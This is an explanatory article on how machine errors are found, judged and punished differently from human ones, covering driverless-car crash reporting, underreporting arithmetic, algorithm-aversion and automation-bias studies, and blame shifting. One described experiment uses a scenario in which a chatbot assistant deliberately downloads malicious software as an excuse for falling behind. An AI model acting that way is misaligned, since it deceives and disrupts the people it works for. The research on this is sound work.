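# Asymmetric scrutiny of machine and human errors, and what it means for catching AI failures

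## What does it mean to inspect machine errors more closely than human ones?

Asymmetric scrutiny is the practice of looking for, judging or punishing an error more strictly when a machine makes it than when a person makes the same one. People complain about it most often in the case of driverless cars, but also with medical software, chatbots and other uses of artificial intelligence (AI). It matters for safety because much of the confidence that AI failures will come to light rests on the belief that everyone is watching the machines, which is true only in some settings.

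In a hypothetical case, an empty driverless car pulls away from the curb at walking pace on a residential street in California and scrapes the door of a parked sedan. The repair will cost $600, and nobody is hurt. The next day, a person driving an ordinary car does exactly the same thing to another parked sedan.

The driverless car's scrape has to be reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. Damage of $1,000 or less can exempt a company from reporting, but not if its own car struck something or was the only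 vehicle involved. So the company must report the scrape by the fifteenth of the following month. A vehicle log, a customer complaint or a news story counts as notice of the crash, even if unverified. NHTSA publishes most of the report, and failing to file one risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day. California also gets a copy, since the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules ties the state's own collision reporting to the federal order.

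When a human driver scrapes a parked car, the scrape probably never enters an official record. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tells the driver to look for the owner, leave a note with a name and address if the owner isn't around, and call the police. But drivers have to file the DMV's *Report of Traffic Accident Occurring in California (SR-1)* only after an injury, a death or damage above $1,000. The police may not file a report either. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists the damage thresholds below which officers may decline to file one. They range from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, and California's is $1,000. If the driver leaves without stopping, the owner doesn't get the driver's name either.

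Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records miss about 60 percent of US crashes that damage only property, 32 percent of crashes that injure someone, and none of the fatal ones. The 60 percent figure is the least certain. A household survey had put the unreported share of damaged vehicles closer to 36 percent, but the researchers raised the estimate after finding many more claims in insurance records than in the survey. Even at the lower figure, many minor human errors go unrecorded.

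For driverless cars, that filter barely exists. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort 2,450 incidents that companies had reported under the federal order. Jang found that only a fifth to a quarter were police-reportable, meaning serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the companies' narratives sometimes omit an injury or airbag deployment that the same report records in another field. Some of the reports also predate 2025, when NHTSA first added a damage threshold for minor crashes.

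The difference in reporting depends on the level of automation, not just on whether a machine is involved. The driverless car is Level 4, meaning it drives itself within set limits and needs nobody ready to take over. If the human driver had been using a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible, the monthly reports on minor damage still wouldn't apply. A company must report a Level 2 crash only if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or another unprotected road user. It doesn't have to report a $600 scrape with Level 2 engaged, just as it wouldn't have to report one with no automation.

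### Finding, judging and punishing

The word "scrutiny" covers how likely someone is to find an error, how strictly people judge it, and how severe the consequences are. People arguing about whether machines are treated fairly tend to switch between these meanings, even though a point about one often has no bearing on the others.

The two scrapes differ in how likely they are to be found. The federal order involves no judgment of the driving, since a company has to report a crash whoever was at fault, even when someone merely alleges that its car contributed to a collision between two other vehicles. Many of the reported crashes will therefore not be the machine's mistake by any reasonable standard. People can also judge a machine harshly when there is no record of its error. A passenger whose driverless taxi mounts a curb may decide never to ride in one again without reporting the incident.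 Better records could even make judgment more lenient, if an investigator can replay the sensor data and see that the other car swerved.

For some years, driverless cars in California faced closer scrutiny of their errors than human drivers did, but looser traffic enforcement. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, yet when the same car made an illegal turn with nobody at the wheel, police had no equivalent of the ticket they could write a human driver. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that created one, which let officers send the manufacturer a notice when its car commits a moving violation. Officers could issue the notices from July 1, 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

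The same rules also allow measures heavier than anything an ordinary driver faces. The California Highway Patrol warns that a driver who fails to file an SR-1 may have their license suspended. The DMV can now restrict a manufacturer's whole fleet, limiting how many cars it runs, where, how fast and in what weather. This heavier consequence isn't automatically unfair, because cars running the same software presumably share the same fault, whereas one person's mistake tells you little about other drivers.

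These parts of scrutiny can vary separately because different people control them. Engineers and regulators decide what gets logged. Passengers, journalists and juries do most of the judging, and penalties depend on legislatures and agencies, which act slowly.

### From an error to a record

A simple model shows what finding does to the numbers:

**recorded errors = exposure × error rate × chance that someone notices × chance that they attribute the error to the machine × chance that someone reports it**

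Exposure is the amount of use in which an error could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Exposure times error rate gives the number of errors that happen. Each of the three chances applies only to errors that passed the earlier steps, so the chance of reporting is the chance that an error is reported once someone has noticed it and traced it to its source. For human errors, "the driver" replaces "the machine." Underreporting is the gap between the errors that happen and the errors that are recorded.

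The model simplifies an argument from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that raw counts mix together how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how readily people report the harm. It also describes a series of filters between a harm and its entry in a database, and says the filters' biases multiply.

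Here is the model with invented numbers, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Invented example | People | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 10 million |
| Scrapes per million miles | 20 | 10 |
| Scrapes that happen | 200 | 100 |
| Chance that someone notices | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance that they trace it to the right driver or car | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Chance that someone reports it | 0.20 | 0.80 |
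| **Scrapes on record** | **24** | **76** |

The driverless cars scrape things half as often as people do but have more than three times as many scrapes on record. A journalist who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the cars scrape things more often. The three chances multiply to 0.12 for people and 0.76 for the cars, so a machine's scrape is about 6.3 times as likely to be recorded. At equal mileage, the cars would have to scrape things less than 16 percent as often as people do (0.12 divided by 0.76) for their record to look better.

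Differences in mileage can also skew the comparison the other way. If people drove a hundred times the mileage, they would have 2,400 recorded scrapes against the cars' 76, and the cars would look much safer for an equally bad reason. The model also includes only real errors, while actual crash records include collisions that were somebody else's fault, which would push the cars' total up further.

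For AI systems other than vehicles, the closest equivalents to NHTSA's file are incident databases, which are public and compiled mostly from news reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, but databases differ in how they treat borderline cases. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, also accepts alleged harms and near misses. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, records potential harms separately as "hazards." When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, although the two probably draw on much of the same news.

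Mengesha and colleagues applied roughly this model to one AI harm. They estimated how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when people in the US seek support. They estimate that such conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number that went wrong rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from 60 percent to about a third, which suggests that chatbots became less dangerous per conversation. Anyone watching only the total number of harmful conversations would conclude the opposite.

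The absolute numbers are questionable because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own product to every chatbot, and because OpenAI measured its failure rate on conversations it described as challenging, which presumably fail more often than typical ones. But the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands to match the public record. After the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary from the OECD's entries, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Those cases involved suicide or other physical harm, which is far rarer than a bad reply, so the ratio between the two numbers isn't meaningful. The cases do show that the failures that reach the public record are the kind that end in a death and a lawsuit.

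### Where the chance of noticing is near zero

Suppose the hypothetical driverless cars from earlier also pass cyclists much too closely 10,000 times in the same 10 million miles, without touching anyone. A close pass leaves no dent, and it isn't a crash under the federal order unless it contributes to an impact. If people notice one pass in a thousand, correctly blame the car for half of those, and report a fifth of the ones they blame on the car, the record will contain one close pass, compared with 76 scrapes.

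If the regulator made companies report every scrape that anybody notices, the record would grow from 77 entries to 96, and close passes would still account for one of them. If the scrape rules stayed the same but close passes rose tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, the record would grow from 77 to 86. The stricter reporting rule would therefore raise the total more than the tenfold rise in close passes, even though that rise would warn of a disaster.

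Nobody can correct for this by working backwards from the record. To estimate the true number of errors, you divide the recorded ones by the chance of recording, and when that chance is one in ten thousand, a small mistake in it produces an enormous mistake in the estimate. If the real chance were one in twenty thousand, a single entry would stand for 20,000 close passes instead of 10,000. And if reports arrive independently and one entry is expected, the record would still be empty about 37 percent of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence of safety.

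Inspecting scrapes closely therefore provides evidence only about scrapes. Catching other errors requires making each kind more likely to be noticed. California is trying to do roughly this with its 2026 rules, which require data on hard braking, system failures and immobilized vehicles, all of which can occur without a collision. But someone had to think of hard braking before the rules could require data on it. One question about AI is therefore which failures still escape because nobody has built a way to notice them, or because the people who notice them cannot tell that a machine was responsible.

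Scrutiny may also change the chance that an error gets reported. In the invented example, suppose the company starts losing customers and permits over each recorded scrape, and responds by reporting 40 percent of the scrapes it knows about instead of 80. The number on record drops from 76 to 38, and the cars appear twice as safe to anyone outside the company, although they have scraped as many doors as before. The federal order discourages this by penalizing the failure to report a scrape rather than the scrape itself, but that works only if someone outside the company can find out about the scrape.

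## Is the same error judged more harshly when a machine makes it?

Psychologists who study this question usually show volunteers a mistake, or describe one, and vary whether a person or a machine made it. The volunteers don't have to find the error or work out who made it. In most of these experiments, people judge the machine more harshly. But the gap shrinks when they think of the job as one that machines normally do, and in cases of unfairness they often judge the person more harshly.

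### Betting against the better forecaster

The experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the field its name. The term means preferring a person to an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer for a business school. They read real files on past applicants, including test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. First, with no money at stake, some participants made 15 predictions and learned after each one how the student had actually done. Others watched the model make 15, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own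 for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, the model's were off by about 23 percentiles on average and their own by about 27. Betting on the model would have earned a typical participant 40 cents more. But people who had watched the model make predictions were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes did not put people off their own judgment in the same way.

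Dietvorst and colleagues got a similar result with a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across five studies, 741 people saw both human and model forecasts, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better. In every study with a comparison group, people who saw both bet on the model less often than people who had not seen its forecasts. Among those who saw the model do better, the drop is statistically clear in three of the four studies where this could be tested.

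The size of the drop varied. The largest study had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63 percent bet on the model if they hadn't watched it and 55 percent if they had. The drop was considerably larger in the first business-school study.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people tolerate errors less from algorithms than from humans. But in most of their studies the human was the participant, so some of this may be people forgiving themselves. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had only watched the model, while confidence in their own predictions fell from 2.7 to 2.5. In the last study, 354 new participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first one. Watching the model lowered confidence in it by 0.44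 points, and watching the stranger lowered confidence in the stranger by 0.32. Among people who watched both, only confidence in the model clearly fell. Confidence therefore still fell more for the model than for the human, but the difference was smaller than when participants judged the model against themselves.

High expectations probably account for some of the rest. In the largest airline study, participants with no experience of the task guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves. People who had watched the model guessed 15 for it, and people who had made their own predictions guessed 8 for themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. Both guesses roughly halved, but the guess for the model started higher, so it fell by 15 states, compared with 9 for people's own performance.

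Dietvorst and colleagues also expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they never see. The harsh reaction starts only after someone notices an error, which seriously limits its value for safety, because a bad algorithm can keep its users' trust if nobody sees its mistakes.

### When people prefer the machine

People often like algorithms before they see any mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's in a range of estimating and forecasting tasks. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, where the control groups also preferred the model, as Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) point out in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*.

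Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by pooling 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and didn't think the task required treating them as individuals. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63). By the usual rule of thumb, the first effect is small and the second is medium.

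MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. People readily turn to AI for stock forecasts, but patients often want a human doctor for skin cancer, even when the AI is more accurate.

These figures describe which adviser people prefer, not how they react to a given error, so they can't settle whether people judge the same mistake differently when a machine makes it. They do suggest that errors matter so much partly because an error can change how capable people think the AI is. Enthusiasm for AI also shouldn't be taken at face value. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behavior, and stronger when separate groups evaluated the human and the AI than when the same people evaluated both. Aversion was also stronger in countries with more education and internet use, so familiarity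 with technology doesn't seem to remove it.

### Judging machines by outcomes and people by intentions

Someone can stop using a forecaster without thinking that it did anything wrong. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) studied moral judgment directly. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the US to read about an action by a human or the same action by a machine. In one scenario, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, a tsunami alert system fails to warn a coastal town (Hidalgo, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Scientific American).

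The researchers then built a statistical model of how morally wrong people rated each action, based on how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Leaving out the constants and smaller terms, the result was roughly:

**wrongness of a machine's action ∝ harm**

**wrongness of a person's action ∝ harm × intention**

Suppose people consider two actions equally harmful but see ten times as much intention in one of them. They rate the more intentional action far worse if a person did both, but rate the two about the same if a machine did. In an accident, people see almost no intention, which excuses a person almost entirely but barely excuses a machine.

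People also tend to see either a lot of intention in what a person does or hardly any, a sharper split than they make for machines. In City Journal's *Man Judging Machine*, Hidalgo says people attribute less intention to machines but don't fully excuse them for accidents.

Machines were judged more harshly than people in scenarios with physical harm and less harshly in scenarios with unfairness. Differences in perceived intention explain most of the fairness result. If a manager turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group, readers probably assume the manager meant to, but they are less likely to assume that about a screening program. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) cites other research in which discrimination by a person outraged people more than discrimination by an AI. Perceived intention doesn't explain most of the physical-harm result, though, and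 people may be warier of machines that can hurt them.

People also focus on outcomes when a machine does nothing. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes an experiment by Malle and colleagues about a runaway trolley, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save four. People expected a robot to pull the lever, and judged a human less severely than a robot for leaving it alone. But when a machine in one of Hidalgo's scenarios prevented a disaster or corrected an injustice, people tended to take the improvement for granted. A machine that causes one accident and prevents five could therefore have a worse reputation than its record deserves.

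All of these findings come from Americans reading short fictional stories, and the book came out before chatbots were common. The fairness result would worry me most if it held for AI in wide use, because a biased system can affect thousands of people without visibly harming any one of them. People would be unlikely to notice the bias, and would judge it leniently if they did.

### The machine as newcomer

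In nearly all of these comparisons, the human is the normal choice and the machine is the new one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, varied which one was described as normal in two experiments with 1,199 participants. In the first, some participants read that human officers normally screened a college's applicants, and others read that an algorithm did. The scenario said that the usual method had been in place for ten years, that 85 percent of the field used it, and that the system depended on it. Participants then learned that either the officer or the algorithm had failed a test, missing 16 of 30 students who went on to drop out. The second experiment used the same design, but the inspector or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

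The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, of how serious and worrying the error was, and the share of participants who still recommended whoever made it.

| Scenario and error maker | Rating, humans are the norm | Rating, algorithms are the norm | Still recommended, humans are the norm | Still recommended, algorithms are the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human | 4.23 | 4.60 | 55% | 18% |
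| Admissions, algorithm | 5.01 | 4.91 | 11% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, human | 4.68 | 4.93 | 48% | 7% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm | 5.36 | 5.16 | 6% | 31% |

When humans were the norm, people were about five times as likely to stick with an admissions officer who made an error as with an algorithm that did. When algorithms were the norm, people no longer favored the human in admissions, and for loudspeakers they were more likely to stick with the algorithm.

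The recommendations probably overstate how much people's judgment changed. Tariq and colleagues had told participants that the system depended on the usual method, which is a decent reason to keep it even if its errors seem terrible. The ratings are a cleaner measure, and people still rated the algorithm worse in every comparison, although the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 in admissions and from 0.69 to 0.23 for loudspeakers. In admissions, this was mostly because people became stricter with the human. If that holds more widely, getting used to machines may raise the standard for people more than it lowers the one for machines. The researchers hadn't preregistered either experiment, so both need repeating.

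Reich and colleagues tested another explanation in seven preregistered studies. They found that people tend to assume a person will learn from a mistake and an algorithm won't, so an algorithm's error looks like proof of a permanent defect. People became more willing to trust an algorithm when their attention was drawn to its ability to learn, for example by showing that its performance had improved over time. Participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments had also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. They were right about a fixed formula, which won't change until somebody rebuilds it. The assumption that an algorithm won't learn is wrong only when the system does improve.

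### Which mistakes put people off

How obvious a mistake is may matter more than whether a person or a machine made it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied errors that even someone with little expertise can confidently recognize. Over four experiments, they found that blatant mistakes put people off algorithms more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. This held for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. In both tasks, people avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. A direct replication of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to algorithm aversion there too.

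If machines make more mistakes that look absurd to a layperson, people could apply the same standard to everyone and still abandon machines more often. This challenges the idea that people are especially intolerant of machine errors. It also means that the errors that most damage a system's reputation needn't be the most dangerous ones. Anyone can see that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word, but a plausible mistake about a drug dose may go unnoticed.

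In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it worked. Failures on simple diagrams did not significantly lower the bids compared with failures on complex ones. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but the researchers think both kinds of failure were about equally noticeable in their setup. The results are therefore compatible if people are put off by how easily they can see a mistake, not by how easy the task was.

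The bids also varied surprisingly little with the error rate. Someone who trusted the demonstration would value the chance at 45 cents with a tool that worked nine times in ten and 25 cents with one that worked half the time, but average bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why even the higher bids were so low. They did not abandon the AI after a few errors, and if anything they responded too little to the difference between a good tool and a poor one. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have treated a person differently.

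### From one machine to all of them

People may also hold one machine's error against other machines. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programs. An AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans.

Manoli and colleagues tested whether one assistant's wrongdoing makes people think worse of others of its kind. In their first study, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally, from 1 to 7.

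One bad chatbot raised the rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, while one bad human raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the increases wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study's other measures of spillover showed no difference between humans and AIs either.

A second study, with 684 people, did find an asymmetry. This time the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The AI's wrongdoing still worsened their views of all AIs, but the human's no longer worsened their views of all humans. The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. The choice of categories also explains part of the result. "Humans in general" includes the participant and everyone they have ever met, so they learn almost nothing new about the group from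 one dishonest assistant. Most people know far fewer AIs. When the groups were comparably narrow, as in the first study, the asymmetry was too small to establish.

It is sensible to spread some blame from one machine to others, as with driverless cars that run the same software. An error is much weaker evidence about a different company's system, and a chatbot's error is weaker evidence still about a medical scanner. These experiments don't separate those cases well, because "AIs in general" covers all of them.

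### Apologies and excuses

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper, reports two experiments on how well companies' attempts to repair the damage after an error work. Participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made an obvious error. Researchers measured how much participants relied on the advice. In studies like this, reliance usually means how far people move their own estimate toward the adviser's, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it.

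After an error and an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human, but people's stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human. Similarly, in the 2015 experiments, watching the model made participants less likely to bet on it, even after the researchers accounted for participants' lower confidence. Surveys that ask people if they trust a system could therefore miss part of their reaction.

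A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore trust. In the weight task, the most effective apology blamed something outside the AI, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had received. This worked better than admitting the AI's own limitations or having a human expert give the same excuse. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) also found that 162 people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but it did not test apologies from humans. If outside excuses also work for real products, a company has a reason to offer one even when its own system was at fault.

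Errors in live conversations are less controlled than staged ones. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students worked with tutors they believed to be human or AI, and reported five instances of mistakes or disputed grading in each condition. That's too few to rule out a difference. When the AI tutor accepted a wrong answer as correct, one student called this "expected" because AI doesn't remember much. Someone who expects little from a machine may forgive its errors quickly or not report them.

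### From volunteers to institutions

The experiments probably transfer best to situations where, as in the experiments, an individual judges a single event from a short account. A customer reading about an accident is in that situation. A juror's situation is less similar, because jurors hear from both sides and have to agree with one another.

Hospitals, regulators and companies can compare thousands of cases, while the forecasting volunteers saw 10 or 15, few enough for luck to matter. Better data might therefore make an institution fairer to a machine than its individual members would be. I wouldn't count on it, because the airline volunteers were reluctant to use a model even when they could see that its error was half theirs. But they didn't have to justify that choice to a colleague who could check the data.

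Hidalgo and colleagues found that when someone in an organization delegates work to AI, people tend to place responsibility higher up the chain of command. An executive who replaces a human reviewer with an AI may therefore receive blame that would once have gone to the reviewer. That could make the executive more cautious about the AI than its error rate justifies, even if the executive has no personal dislike of algorithms. In other settings, people blame a nearby worker, or rely too much on the machine and miss the error.

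The newcomer effect is the most likely to carry over to institutions, because they have their own conventions and write them into rules. But a strict rule doesn't prove aversion. NHTSA's stricter reporting rule for driverless cars may reflect a need for more data on a technology with a short track record. A better test would be whether an institution relaxes its demands as the record grows. Because an agency has to amend its rule to do so, it may change more slowly than volunteers in an experiment, who can change their standard after reading one paragraph about what is normal.

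## When do machine errors draw less attention than human ones?

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, people who work with a machine often don't know that something has gone wrong, or whether a person or a machine caused it. They may accept the machine's mistake without checking, and if the harm emerges later, they may blame a person for it. Even when people know that an algorithm discriminated, they tend to be less angry than when a person discriminates in the same way.

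### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, so its errors get through. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice. For example, a pharmacist might fill a prescription at the wrong dose because software suggested it. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because no alert appeared, as when a pharmacist misses a dangerous drug combination that the software didn't flag.

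*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured errors of commission among 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer.

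In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer because of the AI 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets. These rates include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

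The cadets' training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who can't tell the aircraft apart have a decent reason to accept whatever advice they're given.

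The study also reports that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 percent of rounds and the cadets in 44.4 percent. These figures are poor evidence that people are far more likely to ignore correct advice than to follow wrong advice, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The researchers counted a rejection whenever someone kept their first answer after correct advice. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so 45 percent of all rounds is about nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Most of the participants counted as rejecting it had probably given the right answer already.

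Participants changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, with a difference of at most about one percentage point in both groups. So the experiment is evidence that people let an adviser's errors through, but not that they trust machines in particular. The cadets paid more attention to quality, and switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which is reasonable if the testing was sound.

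Errors of omission are harder to study, and this experiment couldn't measure them because a round without advice ended as soon as the participant had answered. They may matter more for catching AI failures, because wrong advice can conflict with something a person sees or knows, while a monitoring system that misses a problem gives its operator nothing to disagree with. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So as a system improves, its users may catch a smaller share of the errors it still makes.

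Checking a machine's work is also tedious, and the design of the task can make people miss more errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Requiring some participants to correct any figure they flagged made them accept more wrong figures, presumably because agreeing with the AI was less work. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured at least a week earlier. Skeptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

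Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. If three people approve the same wrong number, it looks better verified than a number one person worked out alone. An employer might reasonably ask reviewers to correct what they flag, then compare their work to check that they were careful, but this comparison could miss an error they all accepted.

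Automation bias is compatible with algorithm aversion because it keeps people from noticing the errors that would trigger the aversion. The same person could accept many subtle mistakes and then stop using the system after noticing an obvious one.

### Less anger at a biased algorithm

Even when people notice an error, they may react less strongly if a machine made it. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judge machines less harshly than humans in scenarios involving unfairness. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied one kind of unfairness, discrimination, in a larger set of experiments reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They told people about a fictional software company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where either a human resources specialist or an algorithm systematically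 gave women lower ratings. Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did.

The difference wasn't significant in the first sample of 240 (p = 0.098), so the researchers recruited more people. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, but the final difference is too clear for that to be a likely explanation. The same team found the effect in five further studies, covering discrimination by race, age and gender. The study that probably deserves the most weight used a roughly representative sample of 1,503 people in the UK. It found the smallest effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

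People were less angry at the algorithm mainly because they thought it was less prejudiced. Once the researchers accounted for perceived prejudice, the difference in outrage disappeared. They then tested this by changing who had written the algorithm, but not which jobs women lost because of it. Participants were about as outraged as they were at a human when the programmers worked for a company known for mistreating women, and clearly less outraged when the company was known for equality.

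The 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms were again less outraged at the algorithm than at a human, and the gap was widest among those who said they knew the most about AI. Perhaps that group was more confident that software has no opinion of women, which is true but has little to do with whether it should screen applicants.

A company can still face as much outrage when its algorithm discriminates as when a person does. In another experiment, participants' outrage at the company ended up at 60 out of 100 when a person had discriminated and 65 when an algorithm had, which was not a significant difference. But participants were already angrier at the company with the algorithm before they heard about any discrimination, because it let software screen applicants, so the discrimination itself added less outrage. In a further study, participants who compared two discriminating companies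 judged the one with the algorithm slightly less negatively. Bigman and colleagues also report that people were less likely to find a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. That contradicts the explanation above, and one researcher worked on both projects. The 2022 work was a conference poster, so the larger body of work should probably count for more, but the effect evidently depends on details that nobody has identified.

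Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, people blamed its developer and user more but did not blame the system itself any more. This pattern is more encouraging for safety, because a lack of outrage at the system does little damage if people direct their anger at those who can fix it. Lima and colleagues are more concerned that a muted reaction to the system could help make harmful stereotypes seem normal.

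People rejected by an algorithm may also be less likely to object. *For Me or Against Me?*, a study of decisions about the participants themselves, found that people reacted less negatively to an unfavorable decision from an AI than from a human, because they thought the AI was fairer. Someone who thinks a rejection was fair has little reason to complain, and complaints are one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a screening tool is biased.

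The tool's operator may not make up for this. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes a hiring experiment in which participants with more negative attitudes toward the group the tool disadvantaged tended to rely on it more and notice its bias less, although the effect on noticing was limited. Operators who share a tool's bias may therefore need to be the most alert to it.

Comparisons with people can further reduce concern about AI. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey experiment in which people found AI hiring less problematic if they had first considered how likely human recruiters were to discriminate. The comparison is fair, since human recruiters do discriminate, but it can also help sellers of hiring software, because buyers who think about biased recruiters may ask fewer questions about the product.

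### Blaming the nearest person

When a person and a machine work together, people can also notice a failure but get angry at the wrong target. Blame shifting means holding a nearby person responsible for a machine's failure, such as its user, supervisor or victim. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named the version that affects operators. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs an excessive share of the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

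Experiments on shared driving partly support the idea that people judge machine errors less harshly. Awad and colleagues (2020) studied cars in which a human and an automated system share control, and found that when both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite both studies in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* and say that whether machines get more or less blame depends on the comparison. One plausible reading is that people blame a machine less when they can also blame a human. They always can with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, because the driver stays responsible.

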